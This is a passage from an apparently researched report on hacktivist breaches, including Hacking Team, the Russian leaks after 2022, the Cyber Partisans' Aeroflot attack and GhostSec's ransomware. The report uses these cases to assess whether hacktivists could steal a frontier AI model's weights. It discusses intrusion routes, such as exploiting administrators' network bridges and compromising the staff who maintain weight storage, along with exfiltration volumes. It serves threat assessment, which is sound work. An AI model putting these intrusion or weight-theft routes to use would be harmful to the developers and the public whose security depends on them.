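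The breach did serious but slow damage to Hacking Team. The Italian government revoked the company's export licence, according to Security Affairs' *Hacked Team heterogony ends*. Fisher had expected the company to go out of business within months and published the guide partly because it hadn't. International Business Times' *Hacking Team Criticizes Media As Hacker Reveals How He Stole 400GB* reported that its products were running again by then.

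In 2019 another Italian firm, InTheCyber, bought a majority stake in Hacking Team and turned it into Memento Labs. When a reporter asked its owner, Paolo Lezzi, whether he feared Fisher would hack the company again, he laughed and said there was little left to damage, according to Motherboard's *Hacking Team New Owner Starting From Scratch*. A year later he said that 20 employees had left and that nobody had properly rebuilt the code since 2015. Fisher was not the only cause of these problems, as former employees said in Motherboard's *Memento Labs, the Reborn Hacking Team, Is Struggling* that the new management did not understand the business and had stopped paying its developers. That same year Vincenzetti posted "Hacking Team is dead" on the old company's LinkedIn page.

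The Russian security firm Kaspersky (2025) linked Hacking Team's successor, Memento Labs, to a new wave of espionage. According to Security Affairs, Kaspersky's researchers believe that Memento kept improving Hacking Team's old code until 2022, when it introduced a new program called Dante. Fisher had boasted that 100 hours of work could undo years of a company's efforts. Hacking Team lost its secrecy, its reputation and probably many of its customers because of the leak, but its successor could still build on the stolen code seven years later.

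### Source code and model weights

RCS was Hacking Team's product, so the theft of its source code is the closest hacktivists have come to stealing an AI developer's weights. The most transferable part of this precedent is the route Fisher took. Hacking Team's administrators had already built a way between its two separated networks for their own convenience, so Fisher did not have to defeat the separation. AI developers also have staff who maintain the systems that store the weights, and an intruder who controls those people's computers can watch how they work and use their permissions. Fisher did this with no known help from an insider, and had a month after breaking in to learn the way to the source code.

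Hacking Team's poor defences make the breach a weaker precedent for stealing AI models, since its staff missed both a six-week intrusion and the transfer of 290 gigabytes in a day. All the data Fisher stole also came to only about a fifth of the size of the two-terabyte model considered earlier.

Even a partial theft would also have been useful to Fisher. If an administrator had discovered the intrusion on 7 June, Fisher would have missed the source code but could still have published 290 gigabytes of embarrassing material. A thief interrupted while copying model weights would have no such fallback unless they had also taken internal email, in which case the failed theft would become an ordinary hack-and-leak.

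Stolen spyware and stolen model weights differ most clearly in what happens after they are published. Spyware depends on secrecy. Once the code is public, antivirus companies can learn to recognise it and software makers can fix the flaws it relies on, so publishing RCS disarmed Hacking Team's customers, at least for a while. Model weights work just as well after everyone has them. Publishing them would end the developer's exclusive control, but the developer could still use the model, and so could everyone else, including governments and companies that the hacktivist opposes. Fisher wanted to take a capability away from people who abused it. That aim would give a hacktivist a reason to steal and publish spyware, but not obviously a frontier model.

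### A police union, a political party and a bank

Fisher's later targets were more varied. In May 2016 Fisher broke into the website of a Catalan police union and published officers' personal details. This breach was much smaller than the one at Hacking Team and closer to LulzSec's attacks.

That summer Fisher claimed responsibility for hacking the AKP, Turkey's ruling party. Fisher supported Rojava, a self-governing region of northern Syria in conflict with Turkey, and had donated €10,000 in bitcoin to its government. A man living there said Fisher had sent his organisation around 100 gigabytes of data, which he passed to a contact who could get it to WikiLeaks. The activists asked WikiLeaks to wait until they had seen what the data contained. Motherboard's *Vigilante Hacker 'Phineas Fisher' Denies Working for the Russian Government* (2019) reports that, according to Fisher and the man in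 Rojava, WikiLeaks published the emails anyway after the attempted coup in Turkey in July. WikiLeaks did not reply to a request for comment.

Fisher said WikiLeaks had a Turkish speaker read the emails and knew they were worthless. The leaked material also included sensitive personal information about thousands of women in Turkey. Fisher had lost control of the data by passing it on. Any hacktivist who relies on others to publish takes this risk, including with stolen model weights, which would be no easier to recover.

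In November 2019 Fisher claimed to have stolen money and documents from the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National Bank. The bank confirmed the data breach, according to Motherboard's *Offshore Bank Targeted By Phineas Fisher Confirms it Was Hacked*, but disputed the theft of money. Cayman News Service's *Hacktivists target CNB in Isle of Man* quotes its statement that there was "no evidence of financial theft or fraud". The bank had good reason to play down a robbery, and Fisher had a motive to claim one because Fisher was about to ask other hackers to believe in a large fund.

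Fisher offered up to $100,000 in cryptocurrency for politically motivated hacks that produced documents of public interest. Motherboard's *Phineas Fisher Offers $100,000 Bounty for Hacks Against Banks and Oil Companies* lists suggested targets including South American mining and livestock companies, the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group and the oil services company Halliburton.

Money of this kind could help with a harder theft, because a hacktivist can use it to buy missing skills or pay an employee for access. Fisher had already asked for such help in 2016, when the guide gave an email address for anyone who wanted to donate zero-days or access inside banks, corporations or governments.

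### The search for Phineas Fisher

Fisher hid behind Tor and other relays, and rented the attack servers with bitcoin. Bitcoin payments are fairly easy to trace, but Fisher used other people's bitcoin, which defeated the investigation, according to the court documents. The trail ended with a man in Nashville, Tennessee, who said he had nothing to do with the hack. The FBI searched his home and took his computers. Italian authorities obtained a warrant for his arrest, but the US State Department blocked it, according to an Italian newspaper report cited in Motherboard's *Italian Prosecutor Makes Request to Close Hacking Team Investigation*.

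American co-operation would probably not have solved the case. Fisher told Motherboard that the coins came from a hacked website that sold bitcoin on scratch cards, and gave details that matched the sealed court documents. The website's founder could not confirm a break-in but thought one would explain how the thief got the codes. If Fisher's account is true, the man in Nashville had been robbed and could not have told the Italians anything about the thief.

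The investigators also lost time on the wrong suspects. Hacking Team publicly blamed sophisticated criminals or a government, but Vincenzetti pressed charges against five former employees, who he said had plotted to destroy the company. The judge called this theory "completely groundless". She also found that the day after the attack, someone inside Hacking Team had connected to the network of a company run by one of the five, Alberto Pelliccione, to make him look responsible. Insiders are an obvious explanation when a company loses its source code, but the Italian investigators spent three years on this theory and found nothing to support it.

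In December 2017 prosecutors asked to drop the case, and the judge closed it in July 2018. Jeremy Hammond had also used Tor, but he talked about his life to a hacking partner who was working for the FBI. Fisher dealt with journalists and with activists in Rojava, but apparently had no partners in the break-ins whom police could turn into informants.

### A hacktivist or a state

The journalist Joseph Menn wrote in *Cult of the Dead Cow*, his 2019 book about hacktivism, that the US government believed Fisher was probably a Russian agent. Russian military intelligence officers had already posed as a lone Romanian hacker, Guccifer 2.0, to leak documents stolen from the US Democratic Party, and as an Islamist group, the Cyber Caliphate, when they took a French television channel off the air. Menn was less certain, telling Motherboard that a Russian operation was at least as plausible as a gifted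 hacker with a moral cause.

Menn's sources relied partly on the AKP leak, which suited Russian foreign policy. There is also some technical evidence. *Can a BEAR Fit Down a Rabbit Hole?* (2016), by the security firm ThreatConnect, examines an internet address that the FBI had connected with attacks on US state election boards. The address had hosted a fake AKP website as part of a phishing campaign against Turkish and Ukrainian politicians. The campaign had circumstantial links to Russia, and sixteen of the AKP officials it targeted also appear in the emails WikiLeaks published.

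This overlap proves little. The published emails came from more than 1,400 accounts, and officials of a ruling party are natural targets for anyone interested in Turkey. The analysts said they could neither confirm nor refute Fisher's claim, and that Fisher and the phishers might have broken in separately. Three years after they wrote, the man in Rojava confirmed that Fisher had sent the data there, which shows at least that Fisher had it.

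Fisher dismissed Menn's case as "impressive mental gymnastics", though Guccifer 2.0 had issued denials too. Italian investigators concluded that the motive was political and ideological, and the closing document mentions no leads to Russia. This is modest support for Fisher, because a state persona would display the same motive. The investigators also never got past a stolen bitcoin payment, so they might well have missed a government's involvement. A source close to US intelligence told Motherboard that the US government was convinced Fisher was a hacktivist, contradicting what Menn had heard.

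Fisher seems more likely to have been a hacktivist than a state actor. The choice of victims fits the anarchist politics that Fisher professed, and Fisher tried to stop the leak that most plausibly served Russia. Some doubt remains, which limits what the Hacking Team theft shows about hacktivists' abilities. Most of the attack used methods that a capable individual could learn, but the claimed zero-day would place Fisher well above other hacktivists, and it is also the part that a state could most easily have supplied.

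## Leaks from Russian organisations after the 2022 invasion

Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers had taken internal email and documents from dozens of Russian organisations, many of them using the name Anonymous. Thousands of other volunteers attacked Russian websites, but most soon gave up. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, who formed before the war, continued their attacks. In July 2025 they and a newer group, Silent Crow, severely disrupted the airline Aeroflot. The groups said they had spent a year inside its network. The attack is the best candidate so far for a sustained hacktivist intrusion into an organisation with professional defenders.

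### Thirty-two organisations in eight weeks

Two days after the invasion, Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), a collective that publishes leaked data, released the first archive, 200 gigabytes of email from the Belarusian weapons manufacturer Tetraedr. The Intercept (2022) listed everything the collective had published from Russia and Belarus by 22 April, which adds up to about 7.2 terabytes of data, mostly email, from 32 organisations.

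The wave of leaks was remarkable for the number of victims rather than the size of any one theft. The largest dataset, 817 gigabytes, came from a regional branch of Roskomnadzor, the agency that censors Russian media. Hackers also took 786 gigabytes from the state broadcaster VGTRK, 728 gigabytes from Gazprom Linde Engineering, which designs gas plants and refineries, and 79 gigabytes of email from the research arm of the pipeline company Transneft. The median dataset was about 150 gigabytes, less than AntiSec took from Stratfor, and even the largest was under half the size of the two-terabyte model considered earlier.

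Most of the hackers were anonymous individuals. Network Battalion 65, a group with its own social media account, supplied the files from VGTRK, the travel agency Continent Express and Mosekspertiza, a state-owned consultancy. According to Thalen's *Hackers steal 900K emails from Russia’s largest state-owned media corporation*, the VGTRK archive held more than 900,000 emails covering over twenty years. The group also attacked a bank, PSCB, and thanked it on Twitter for storing so many passwords in its staff's web browsers. Passwords saved in browsers are an ordinary weakness, like the reused passwords at HBGary Federal. The group then wished the bank luck in recovering its data without the group's help, which suggests that it had locked or removed the bank's own copies, as ransomware gangs do.

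One of the most damaging leaks came from the Russian ransomware group Conti. The group declared its support for the invasion on 25 February, and two days later a Ukrainian security researcher published two years of its chat logs along with its hacking tools and source code. Two days is very little time to break into such a group, so the researcher may already have had access when the declaration gave them a reason to use it.

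Journalists examined several of the leaks and found them credible. A reporter found footage of missile tests and diagrams of weapons systems in the Tetraedr archive. Meduza, a Russian news site based in Latvia, used the Roskomnadzor files to show that the agency had been monitoring the internet for "antimilitarism" since at least 2020. A Twitter persona supplied 22.5 gigabytes that it attributed to Russia's central bank, but The Intercept described that origin only as alleged. Three hackers broke into the pipeline builder Gazregion at about the same time and submitted overlapping copies, so a count of submissions would include Gazregion three times.

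The hackers and their supporters exaggerated the campaign's effects more than the material it leaked. Two days after the invasion, hackers put anti-war videos on several state television channels, but normal programmes returned within minutes. Computer security experts told The Moscow Times (2022) that the attacks of those weeks had been short-lived and done little political or economic damage. The leaked documents also had few readers. Almost all the documents were in Russian, and Russia had blocked the outlets most likely to report on them.

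### How DDoSecrets handles stolen data

The American reporter Emma Best founded DDoSecrets in 2018 with an anonymous partner called The Architect. Its members do no hacking. According to The Record's *How DDoSecrets built the go-to home for Russian leaks*, hackers, leakers and private collectors contact them through encrypted messengers or email, and they use Tor to hide their sources' identities. The members then review the data and decide whether publishing it would serve the public interest.

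If the collective accepts a dataset, it organises and compresses the files, then releases them through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another. This is cheap because no single server has to carry the load, and it makes a release almost impossible to withdraw. The collective also helps newsrooms search the material. It did this on an estimated budget of $24,000 a year, and until shortly before the summer of 2022 everyone worked unpaid. By then it had published 58 Russian datasets, and hackers had sent it more than 12 million Russian documents since the invasion.

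DDoSecrets gave 15 gigabytes of email from the charity wing of the Russian Orthodox Church only to journalists and researchers who asked, because the messages might contain private information about individuals. It refused all leaks from Ukraine. Best said the group had linked every one of them to state-sponsored hackers or psychological operations, and saw no clear public interest in them.

DDoSecrets can check whether an archive looks like a working company's email, and with Gazregion it could offer three copies for comparison. But it usually cannot establish who an anonymous hacker is, and a state may pose as a hacktivist. It therefore published the Russian datasets with a warning about malware, altered or planted data, and fake personas. The Intercept's reporter, who advises the collective, accepted that nobody could be certain the sources were hacktivists.

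Hacktivists can now leave the storage and publicity of stolen data to a publisher that has handled both many times. AntiSec had trouble with both after the Stratfor hack. Hacktivists still have to get the data out of the victim's network themselves.

### Volunteers who lost interest

Two days after the invasion, the Ukrainian government called on sympathetic hackers to join the IT Army of Ukraine, a Telegram channel that posted lists of Russian targets and supplied tools for attacking them. At its peak the channel had more than 300,000 subscribers. Some commentators predicted that civilians would fight a cyberwar.

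Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, measured what the civilians did between 1 January and 30 June 2022. They collected about 358,000 reports of defaced websites from five archives where defacers post them, and about 275,000 remained after they removed duplicates and invalid claims. They recorded 1.7 million DDoS attacks with honeypots, decoy servers that imitate the misconfigured machines attackers use to amplify traffic. They also gathered 441 announcements from the IT Army's channel, with nearly 58,000 replies, and interviewed two defacers, one from a team that had attacked Russia and one from a team that had attacked Ukraine.

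Russia's share of the world's defacements jumped from 0.6% the day before the invasion to 14.5% on the day of the invasion. That was only 209 websites, 178 of them defaced by one person, and the numbers returned to normal after about two weeks. DDoS attacks rose about a week after the invasion and declined sharply after roughly a month. One interviewee said, "I join fast and leave fast". Over the whole six months, defacers hit 5,899 Russian and Ukrainian sites, about 2% of the world total, and left a message supporting either side on just 389 of them. Amusement and reputation were much more common motives.

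The IT Army had some influence on DDoS attacks, since 31% of the internet addresses it listed also appeared in the honeypot records. Defacers ignored it almost completely, hitting only 59 of its 3,845 listed targets and none on the day it named them. The honeypots probably missed some of the volunteers' attacks, because they detect only traffic that attackers bounce off other machines, and volunteers may have sent theirs directly. But replies, views and forwards in the channel also fell, which points to a real loss of interest. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) found the same quick rise and fall, on a smaller scale, after war broke out between Israel and Hamas in 2023.

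Vu and colleagues left hack-and-leak campaigns out of their measurements because they thought the prominent leaks needed a commitment that these volunteers did not have. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the best hacktivists, but good evidence that size and anger alone do not make a crowd of volunteers capable of theft.

### The Belarusian Cyber Partisans

The Cyber Partisans formed in 2020, after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a disputed election and his police crushed the protests that followed. The handful of founders came from Belarus's technology industry and had to learn hacking from scratch, according to The Record's *How Belarusian hacktivists are using digital tools to fight back*. Euromaidan Press' *Belarusian cyber-guerillas have a victory plan for the revolution* reports that the group had about 15 people in 2021. Three or four of them broke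 into computers, and the rest analysed data and did other work. The group had 60 members by autumn 2022, and later 30 core members and nearly 70 volunteers.

Those figures come from the group itself, mostly through Yuliana Shemetovets, its spokesperson and only public member. Outsiders have checked some of its data. DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* describes a test in which the German broadcaster gave the hackers the name of a Belarusian employee. Within minutes they produced passport photos, an address and details of the employee's parents. The data included a typing error that was also in the passport.

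The Cyber Partisans have organised themselves on the assumption that members may be arrested. Members do not know one another's names. A member may write a program for an attack without learning where others will use it, and only the people carrying out an intrusion discuss it. The group votes on strategy and has no hierarchy. Checks on applicants can last six months, because agents of the Belarusian KGB have tried to join by posing as IT experts. Shemetovets has no access to the stolen data, so that kidnappers could not get it from her. An informant in the group would probably learn much less than Monsegur did in LulzSec.

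Donations have helped too. The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war* reports that donors gave enough for some core members to leave their jobs and hack full-time. Shemetovets denies taking funds from Western governments, according to TRT World's *How I became the spokesperson for a secretive Belarusian 'hacktivist' group*.

The group's best-known inside source is Bypol, an association of former Belarusian security officials who joined the opposition. Bypol has helped the hackers identify officers who gave unlawful orders, and has received data in return. Its members' knowledge of how the security services work can save an intruder weeks of looking around, but they no longer have working passwords to share. Shemetovets says that cyberattacks also make the government hunt for traitors among its own staff. This can happen even if no one on the staff is helping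 the group.

Shemetovets describes two ways the hackers work. In a sabotage attack, they enter a network, plant destructive software for later and leave quickly. In the other, which they call holding the front line, they keep hidden access to as many networks as possible, copy data and slowly gain more permissions. They find new ways into systems every day and expect to lose some of them if they take a week off. They usually adapt well-known tools instead of writing their own. To protect their methods, they sometimes wait a year before announcing a hack.

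Their early victims were not well defended. Shemetovets said that the Belarusian railway, which the group attacked in 2022 to slow Russian troop movements, was still using Windows XP, released in 2001. She told Kirichenko (2025), in *In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka*, that the state had since improved only slightly. She also said that the group struggled to find skilled people willing to do monotonous and risky work, and that many volunteers did not stay long. Even this group loses volunteers much as the IT Army did, and depends on a small core.

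### Aeroflot, July 2025

On the morning of 28 July 2025, Aeroflot lost its computer systems, from email to passenger check-in. It cancelled more than 100 flights and stranded tens of thousands of people. The Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow claimed the attack and said they had spent a year in the airline's network, copied 22 terabytes of data and destroyed about 7,000 physical and virtual servers.

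Silent Crow's members are unknown. *Three major attacks in six months* (Pylypiv, 2025) reports that the group had announced itself only that year. In January it had claimed to have copied two billion records from Rosreestr, Russia's property registry, and had published about 82,000 rows. Rosreestr denied any leak. The independent outlet *Agentstvo* checked a random sample of 15 people and found that their details were genuine, according to The Insider's *Hackers say they stole 23 terabytes from Russia’s state statistics agency* (2026). This check supported the published rows but could not show that the group had the rest of the two billion records.

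The Prosecutor General's Office said that a cyberattack had caused the failure at Aeroflot and opened a criminal case, but did not name the attackers (The Moscow Times, 2025). The airline spoke only of a malfunction. When officials denied that any data had leaked, the hackers published what they said was the chief executive's flight history (The Moscow Times, *Hackers Claim to Publish Aeroflot CEO’s Flight History After Cyberattack*, 2025).

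The fullest account comes from The Bell, an independent Russian outlet that spoke to anonymous sources close to the company and the investigation. Meduza's *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia’s flagship airline* (2025) summarises its findings. The Record's *Russia’s flagship airline hacked through little-known tech vendor, according to new report* adds details from a technical report by Aeroflot's contractors, though The Record could not verify The Bell's work.

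According to these accounts, the hackers first broke into Bakka Soft, a small Moscow company that developed apps for Aeroflot and had remote access to its systems. Some of the airline's servers did not require a second proof of identity at login, so the contractor's access was enough to get in. The intruders then obtained powerful accounts in the system that manages users and their permissions, and installed about two dozen malicious programs. On the day of the attack, they started a process designed to wipe some 10,000 workstations. Staff cut the offices' outside connections, then shut off power to whole floors to limit the damage.

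The Bell's sources describe two separate intrusions rather than an unbroken year inside the airline. Someone noticed the intruders at Bakka Soft in January 2025 and removed them, but nobody tightened security enough, and they returned through the same company in May. The groups may have counted the year from their first entry at the contractor, or may have kept a foothold that nobody found. Their final stay appears to have lasted between two and three months, including time in the contractor's network, which is still longer than Phineas Fisher's 44 days at Hacking Team.

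The figure of 7,000 servers also comes only from the hackers. There is better evidence for the attack on the workstations and the loss of the airline's central login system. Aeroflot said it had restored its flight schedule by the following afternoon, according to Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot’s aftermath* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the "complete" destruction the hackers announced. But for months afterwards, employees did jobs such as assigning pilots to flights by hand, partly because any backup might contain the attackers' software. Cancellations alone cost at least 260 million roubles, about $3.3 million, and The Bell estimated the total damage at tens of millions of dollars.

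The hackers did steal data, and they published internal documents, including Aeroflot's security strategy, recordings of conversations, and more than three gigabytes of other files, some of them pilots' medical records. One document, signed by a Defence Ministry representative, referred to military transport, although the airline says it has no part in the war. Three gigabytes is about one part in 7,000 of the total the hackers claimed, and they have not proven that they took the rest.

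The claim is at least physically possible. Copying 22 terabytes at a steady 100 megabits per second takes about 20 days, and the hackers had two months. If they really took that much, they moved eleven times the volume of the two-terabyte model without anyone stopping them. Unlike a model thief, though, they could leave out anything too closely guarded. They also say they took call recordings and camera footage, which quickly add up to terabytes.

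Aeroflot was a harder target than any earlier victim in this history. It spent about $10.8 million on cybersecurity in 2024, and its suppliers included Kaspersky and Solar, two of Russia's best-known security firms. Another supplier, Bastion, had dealt with the January breach at Bakka Soft, so the defenders knew about the intruders six months before the attack. But two departments shared responsibility for security, each with its own budget and contractors, and basic precautions were missing. The case shows that hacktivists can return to a large organisation after defenders have detected them once, but not that they could defeat a company that had responded properly the first time.

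### A health network and a statistics agency

Two cases made public in the autumn of 2026 suggest that Aeroflot was not a lucky exception. *Belarusian hacktivists spent two years inside Russian healthcare network, researchers say* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the first. Solar, a security firm owned by the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom, said it had found the Cyber Partisans in a Russian healthcare organisation's network in December 2025 and had traced the first signs of them to early 2024. They had read sensitive medical data and destroyed nothing. Solar thought they were keeping their access so they could spy and reach other organisations that trusted this one.

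The hackers then claimed less than Solar had credited them with. They told Antoniuk, for *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network* (2026), that they had entered the Moscow Department of Health in 2023, taken full control with little effort, stayed for months and then let the access lapse because the network was not a priority. Hacktivists rarely understate their achievements, so this is more believable than most of their claims. However, Solar found a newer version of the group's spying program, Vasilek, than the one Kaspersky had described in 2025. Unless Kaspersky's copy was already old, somebody was probably still maintaining the access long after 2023. Solar and the hackers agree that the group stayed in a large network for months without anyone noticing, which is the point that matters most here.

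The second case was another joint operation with Silent Crow. On the night before 1 November 2026, the two groups defaced the websites of Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, and said they had destroyed many of its servers. They claimed to have reached about 25,000 computers and taken 23 terabytes of data, including information on Russian military deaths. They said they got in about six months earlier, spent four months quietly spreading through the network and copying documents, and prepared the destruction during the last month. They described Rosstat's security as more robust than Aeroflot's (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers*).

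Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, confirmed "targeted destructive cyberattacks" from 29 October to 1 November. It said it had detected them promptly and found no evidence that anyone had compromised its databases or taken protected information. On 4 November the pro-Ukraine hackers published eight files, which The Insider examined in *Pro-Ukraine hackers release files stolen from Russia’s Rosstat* (2026). One spreadsheet put unpaid wages in the occupied part of Ukraine's Donetsk region at 3.13 billion roubles in May 2023, more than four times the figure Rosstat had published for the whole of Russia. A letter told officials to leave the occupied regions out of national statistics.

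The files make Rosstat's denial hard to believe, although nobody outside the agency has authenticated them. One contains wage figures for April 2026, so if it is genuine, someone copied it after that month, which fits the claim of a break-in around May. The eight files are not enough to confirm that 23 terabytes were taken. Rosstat's statement is also consistent with a long intrusion, because the attackers could have been in its systems well before it detected an attack on 29 October.

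### What the war supplied

Volunteers were the most obvious thing the war brought hacktivists, but probably the least important. The Cyber Partisans doubled in size in 2022, but they needed a few skilled people who would stay for years, and they still have trouble finding such people.

The hackers benefited more from being tolerated in the countries where they lived. In April 2022 the journalist Micah Lee wrote that Russia was "fair game" for hackers for the first time in the internet's history (Lee, 2022). Most of the Cyber Partisans live outside Belarus, out of reach of the governments they attack. Shemetovets lives in the United States, and in December 2023 she took part in talks between a Belarusian delegation and the State Department. By contrast, Jeremy Hammond received ten years in prison for hacking American targets. In July 2026 Russia's Supreme Court declared both the Cyber Partisans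 and Silent Crow extremist organisations, and the two groups attacked Rosstat about three months later. Few Western police forces have had much reason to break these groups up, but that would quickly change if the groups stole from an American AI company.

It is harder to assess whether intelligence services helped the hackers. In the known cases, the hackers helped Ukraine. Shemetovets has met Ukrainian security officials to discuss what data they could use, and the group says it gave them the correspondence of a company involved in making Russia's Orlan drones. Ukraine has never publicly acknowledged working with the group, and its security service told The Record that it would disclose details of its operations after winning the war. No public evidence shows that Ukraine supplied tools or access in return, but such help would be secret. State help is even harder to rule out for Silent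 Crow, because nobody has identified its members. If a state did help, the Aeroflot attack would be weaker evidence of what hacktivists can do alone.

The departure of Western suppliers may have weakened the victims' defences. Vu and colleagues note that Russia lost access to foreign service providers after the invasion, and Shemetovets says that Belarus has difficulty acquiring the technology to protect itself. But this explains little of the Aeroflot breach. Aeroflot had capable Russian security firms, and the attackers got in through a contractor's remote access and a missing login check, mistakes that companies in countries at peace also make.

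The war also gave the hackers a cause that people would donate to. Donations gave the Cyber Partisans' core members the time to maintain access to networks for months, which hardly anyone can do alongside a job. GhostSec, another hacktivist group that took part in the war, funded itself through ransomware.

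## GhostSec's move into ransomware and back

GhostSec ran a ransomware business from October 2023 to May 2024 and said that the proceeds paid for its hacktivism. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. If the business also gave the group better skills or a way into better-defended networks, other hacktivists could gain them the same way. Much of the evidence about GhostSec comes from its own posts and interviews. Outsiders who have checked its technical claims have usually found something real but much less impressive than the group said.

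### From Islamic State to industrial controllers

GhostSec came out of Anonymous in 2015, after the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and began taking down websites and social media accounts that Islamic State used for propaganda. It left an advertisement for Prozac on one site, according to Red Hot Cyber's *RHC GhostSec interview* (2025). Later that year some members started co-operating with the authorities and left to form the Ghost Security Group. GhostSec told the interviewers that those who stayed did not want to be "on a leash like dogs".

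After Russia invaded Ukraine, GhostSec sided with Kyiv and became more interested in industrial systems. In July 2022 it claimed to have caused a fire at a Russian power station, which would be far harder than anything outsiders have confirmed it doing. Two months later it said it had breached 55 industrial controllers in Israel. Its proof included a video of someone logging in to a controller's administration page, according to Cybersecurity Help's *GhostSec hacktivist group claims to have breached 55 Berghof PLCs across Israel*. The industrial security firm Otorio investigated that claim and another about an Israeli water system. BornCity's *GhostSec targets again water hygiene* (2022) reports that the access to the water system was real, but that the owner had connected it to the internet and never changed the default password.

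In January 2023, GhostSec made its most disputed claim, that it had encrypted "the first RTU in history", a device in Belarus. An RTU, or remote terminal unit, passes data and commands between machinery in the field and a control room. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Experts Cast Doubt on Hackers’ ICS Ransomware Claims* reported the views of specialists who had studied the group's screenshots. The device was a Teleofis RTU968, which its Russian maker describes as a 3G router for connecting commercial and industrial sites to the internet. It ran a common version of Linux, and ransomware for Linux already existed. The security firm Claroty found that the router had an easily cracked default password and counted nearly 200 of these routers exposed to the internet in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The researcher Joe Slowik noticed that the program had failed to encrypt files that were in use,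 which limited the harm it could do.

GhostSec's attack was real. The screenshots did show encrypted files, and the maker does label the router an RTU. But Otorio pointed out that attacking a typical RTU this way would take knowledge of industrial engineering tools and practice on real equipment, and this router required neither. When Giaimo (2023) asked the hackers about the attack that month for *Interview with a Member of the GhostSec Group*, critics were already saying that they only wanted attention. By March, the analysts who had looked into the claim thought the group had overstated it, according to Kapellmann Zafra, Lunden and Brubaker (2023) in *We (Did!) Start the Fire*. GhostSec was evidently good at finding carelessly configured devices, but it exaggerated their importance.

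A theft in August 2023 is more relevant to AI models. Biometric Update reported that GhostSec published about 26 gigabytes of data from the Iranian software company FANAP, including source code for Behnama, a video surveillance system with facial recognition. Hackread's *GhostSec Claim Breaching Iranian Govt Surveillance Software Tool* put the figure at about 20 gigabytes. GhostSec said that the Iranian government used Behnama to watch its citizens, and that the group had released only the code and no images of faces. As Phineas Fisher had done with Hacking Team, GhostSec took a surveillance company's own product, though the data was little more than one per cent of the size of the two-terabyte model considered earlier. GhostSec launched its ransomware two months later, so it could steal source code before it had a criminal business.

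### How GhostLocker worked

In July 2023 GhostSec announced an alliance with Stormous, a ransomware gang, and the two claimed to have extorted three Cuban ministries. In August they joined ThreatSec, SiegedSec and Blackforums in a collective called the Five Families, named after the New York mafia. The collective then tried to extort money from a Brazilian organisation, Alfa Comercial, and over the Cuban president's website, according to Rapid7's *From Ideology to Financial Gain* (2025). SOCRadar's *Dark Web Profile* (2024) traces the co-operation between GhostSec and Stormous back to 2022 and says that the other members of the Five Families probably expelled SiegedSec later.

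GhostSec launched its own ransomware service, GhostLocker, in October 2023. In such a service, developers write the ransomware and run a control panel, and often a website where they threaten to publish stolen files. Affiliates break into victims' networks and run the ransomware there. They pay the developers a fee, a share of each ransom, or both. Affiliates who cannot break in themselves can buy working logins from sellers usually called access brokers.

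A hacktivist group could gain from any role in this trade. As an affiliate, it would get a finished program and could buy access to networks it could not have entered by itself. As a developer, it would earn money from other people's break-ins. GhostSec was mainly a developer. In January 2024 it advertised the second version of GhostLocker for $999 to the first ten buyers and $1,199 after that, plus 12% of their earnings.

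In February 2024 GhostSec also offered logins for sale on its Telegram channel, which RansomLook has archived. It priced a login to what it called the largest private bank in Ecuador at $10,000, and one to an American internet provider at $20,000. If the logins worked, the group chose quick money over trying to get further into the bank. It may have needed the cash, or it may have doubted that it could get much further. None of the archived posts show the group buying access.

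The fullest technical analysis comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research team, which examined GhostLocker 2.0 in March 2024. The program copied selected types of file to the group's server, then encrypted the originals and left a note giving the victim seven days to make contact. Criminals call this double extortion, because a victim with good backups may still pay to keep the files private. The copy that Cisco Talos analysed took only Word and Excel documents, which are useful for blackmailing an ordinary company but don't contain a model's weights. An affiliate could easily change the list of file types. Getting the program onto a machine that held the weights would be harder, and GhostLocker did not help with that.

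Cisco Talos also found two tools for attacking websites. Deep Scan listed a site's links and the software behind it, and GhostPresser let an attacker change settings and create users on a compromised WordPress site. Both contained placeholders for unwritten functions. The tools suited the attacks on public websites that hacktivists had always carried out.

GhostSec and Stormous claimed joint victims in 17 countries, including Cuba, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa. Cisco Talos compiled the list from the groups' own announcements, so it may include victims who lost little or nothing. The partners listed their largest ransom as $500,000 on their website, but Cisco Talos could not tell whether anyone had paid it. If someone did, GhostSec's advertised 12% share would have been $60,000.

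In January 2024 GhostSec's channel announced a breach of PT KAI, Indonesia's national railway. The attackers said they had entered the company's virtual private network through several employees' accounts and copied employee and customer data. They did not explain how they got the accounts, which they could have stolen or bought. A day later they complained that the railway had suspended its portals, changed passwords and expelled them, and insisted that they had been inside for about a week. Even by their own account, they stayed for far less time than Fisher's 44 days at Hacking Team or the months that the Cyber Partisans spent in Russian networks.

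### The return to hacktivism

On 15 May 2024 GhostSec announced that it was leaving crime, saying it had "obtained enough funding" and no longer needed ransomware. In the same message it cut the price of lifetime membership of its private channel from $400 to $250 for a week, which hints that the funding was modest.

The group's leader, who calls himself Sebastian Dante Alexander, gave a longer explanation in The Record's *Road to redemption*. He said that GhostSec first sold stolen databases to cover its running costs, but that larger operations, such as attacks on industrial systems, needed more money. According to him, everyone in the group agreed to the move into ransomware. Affiliates had to name their targets in advance, he said, and GhostSec would expel anyone who attacked a hospital and give the victim the decryption key for free. He also said that when affiliates hit schools or colleges,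 GhostSec halted the attack in 90% of cases.

GhostSec's exit from ransomware did more to protect its customers than their victims. The group gave Stormous the code for GhostLocker's third version and moved its customers to Stormous's service. Stormous also took over the Five Families. According to SOCRadar, Stormous had attacked health and education organisations before, so GhostSec had no good reason to expect it to follow GhostSec's rules. A year later, Stormous was still running a ransomware service, which Rapid7 thought was a continuation of GhostLocker.

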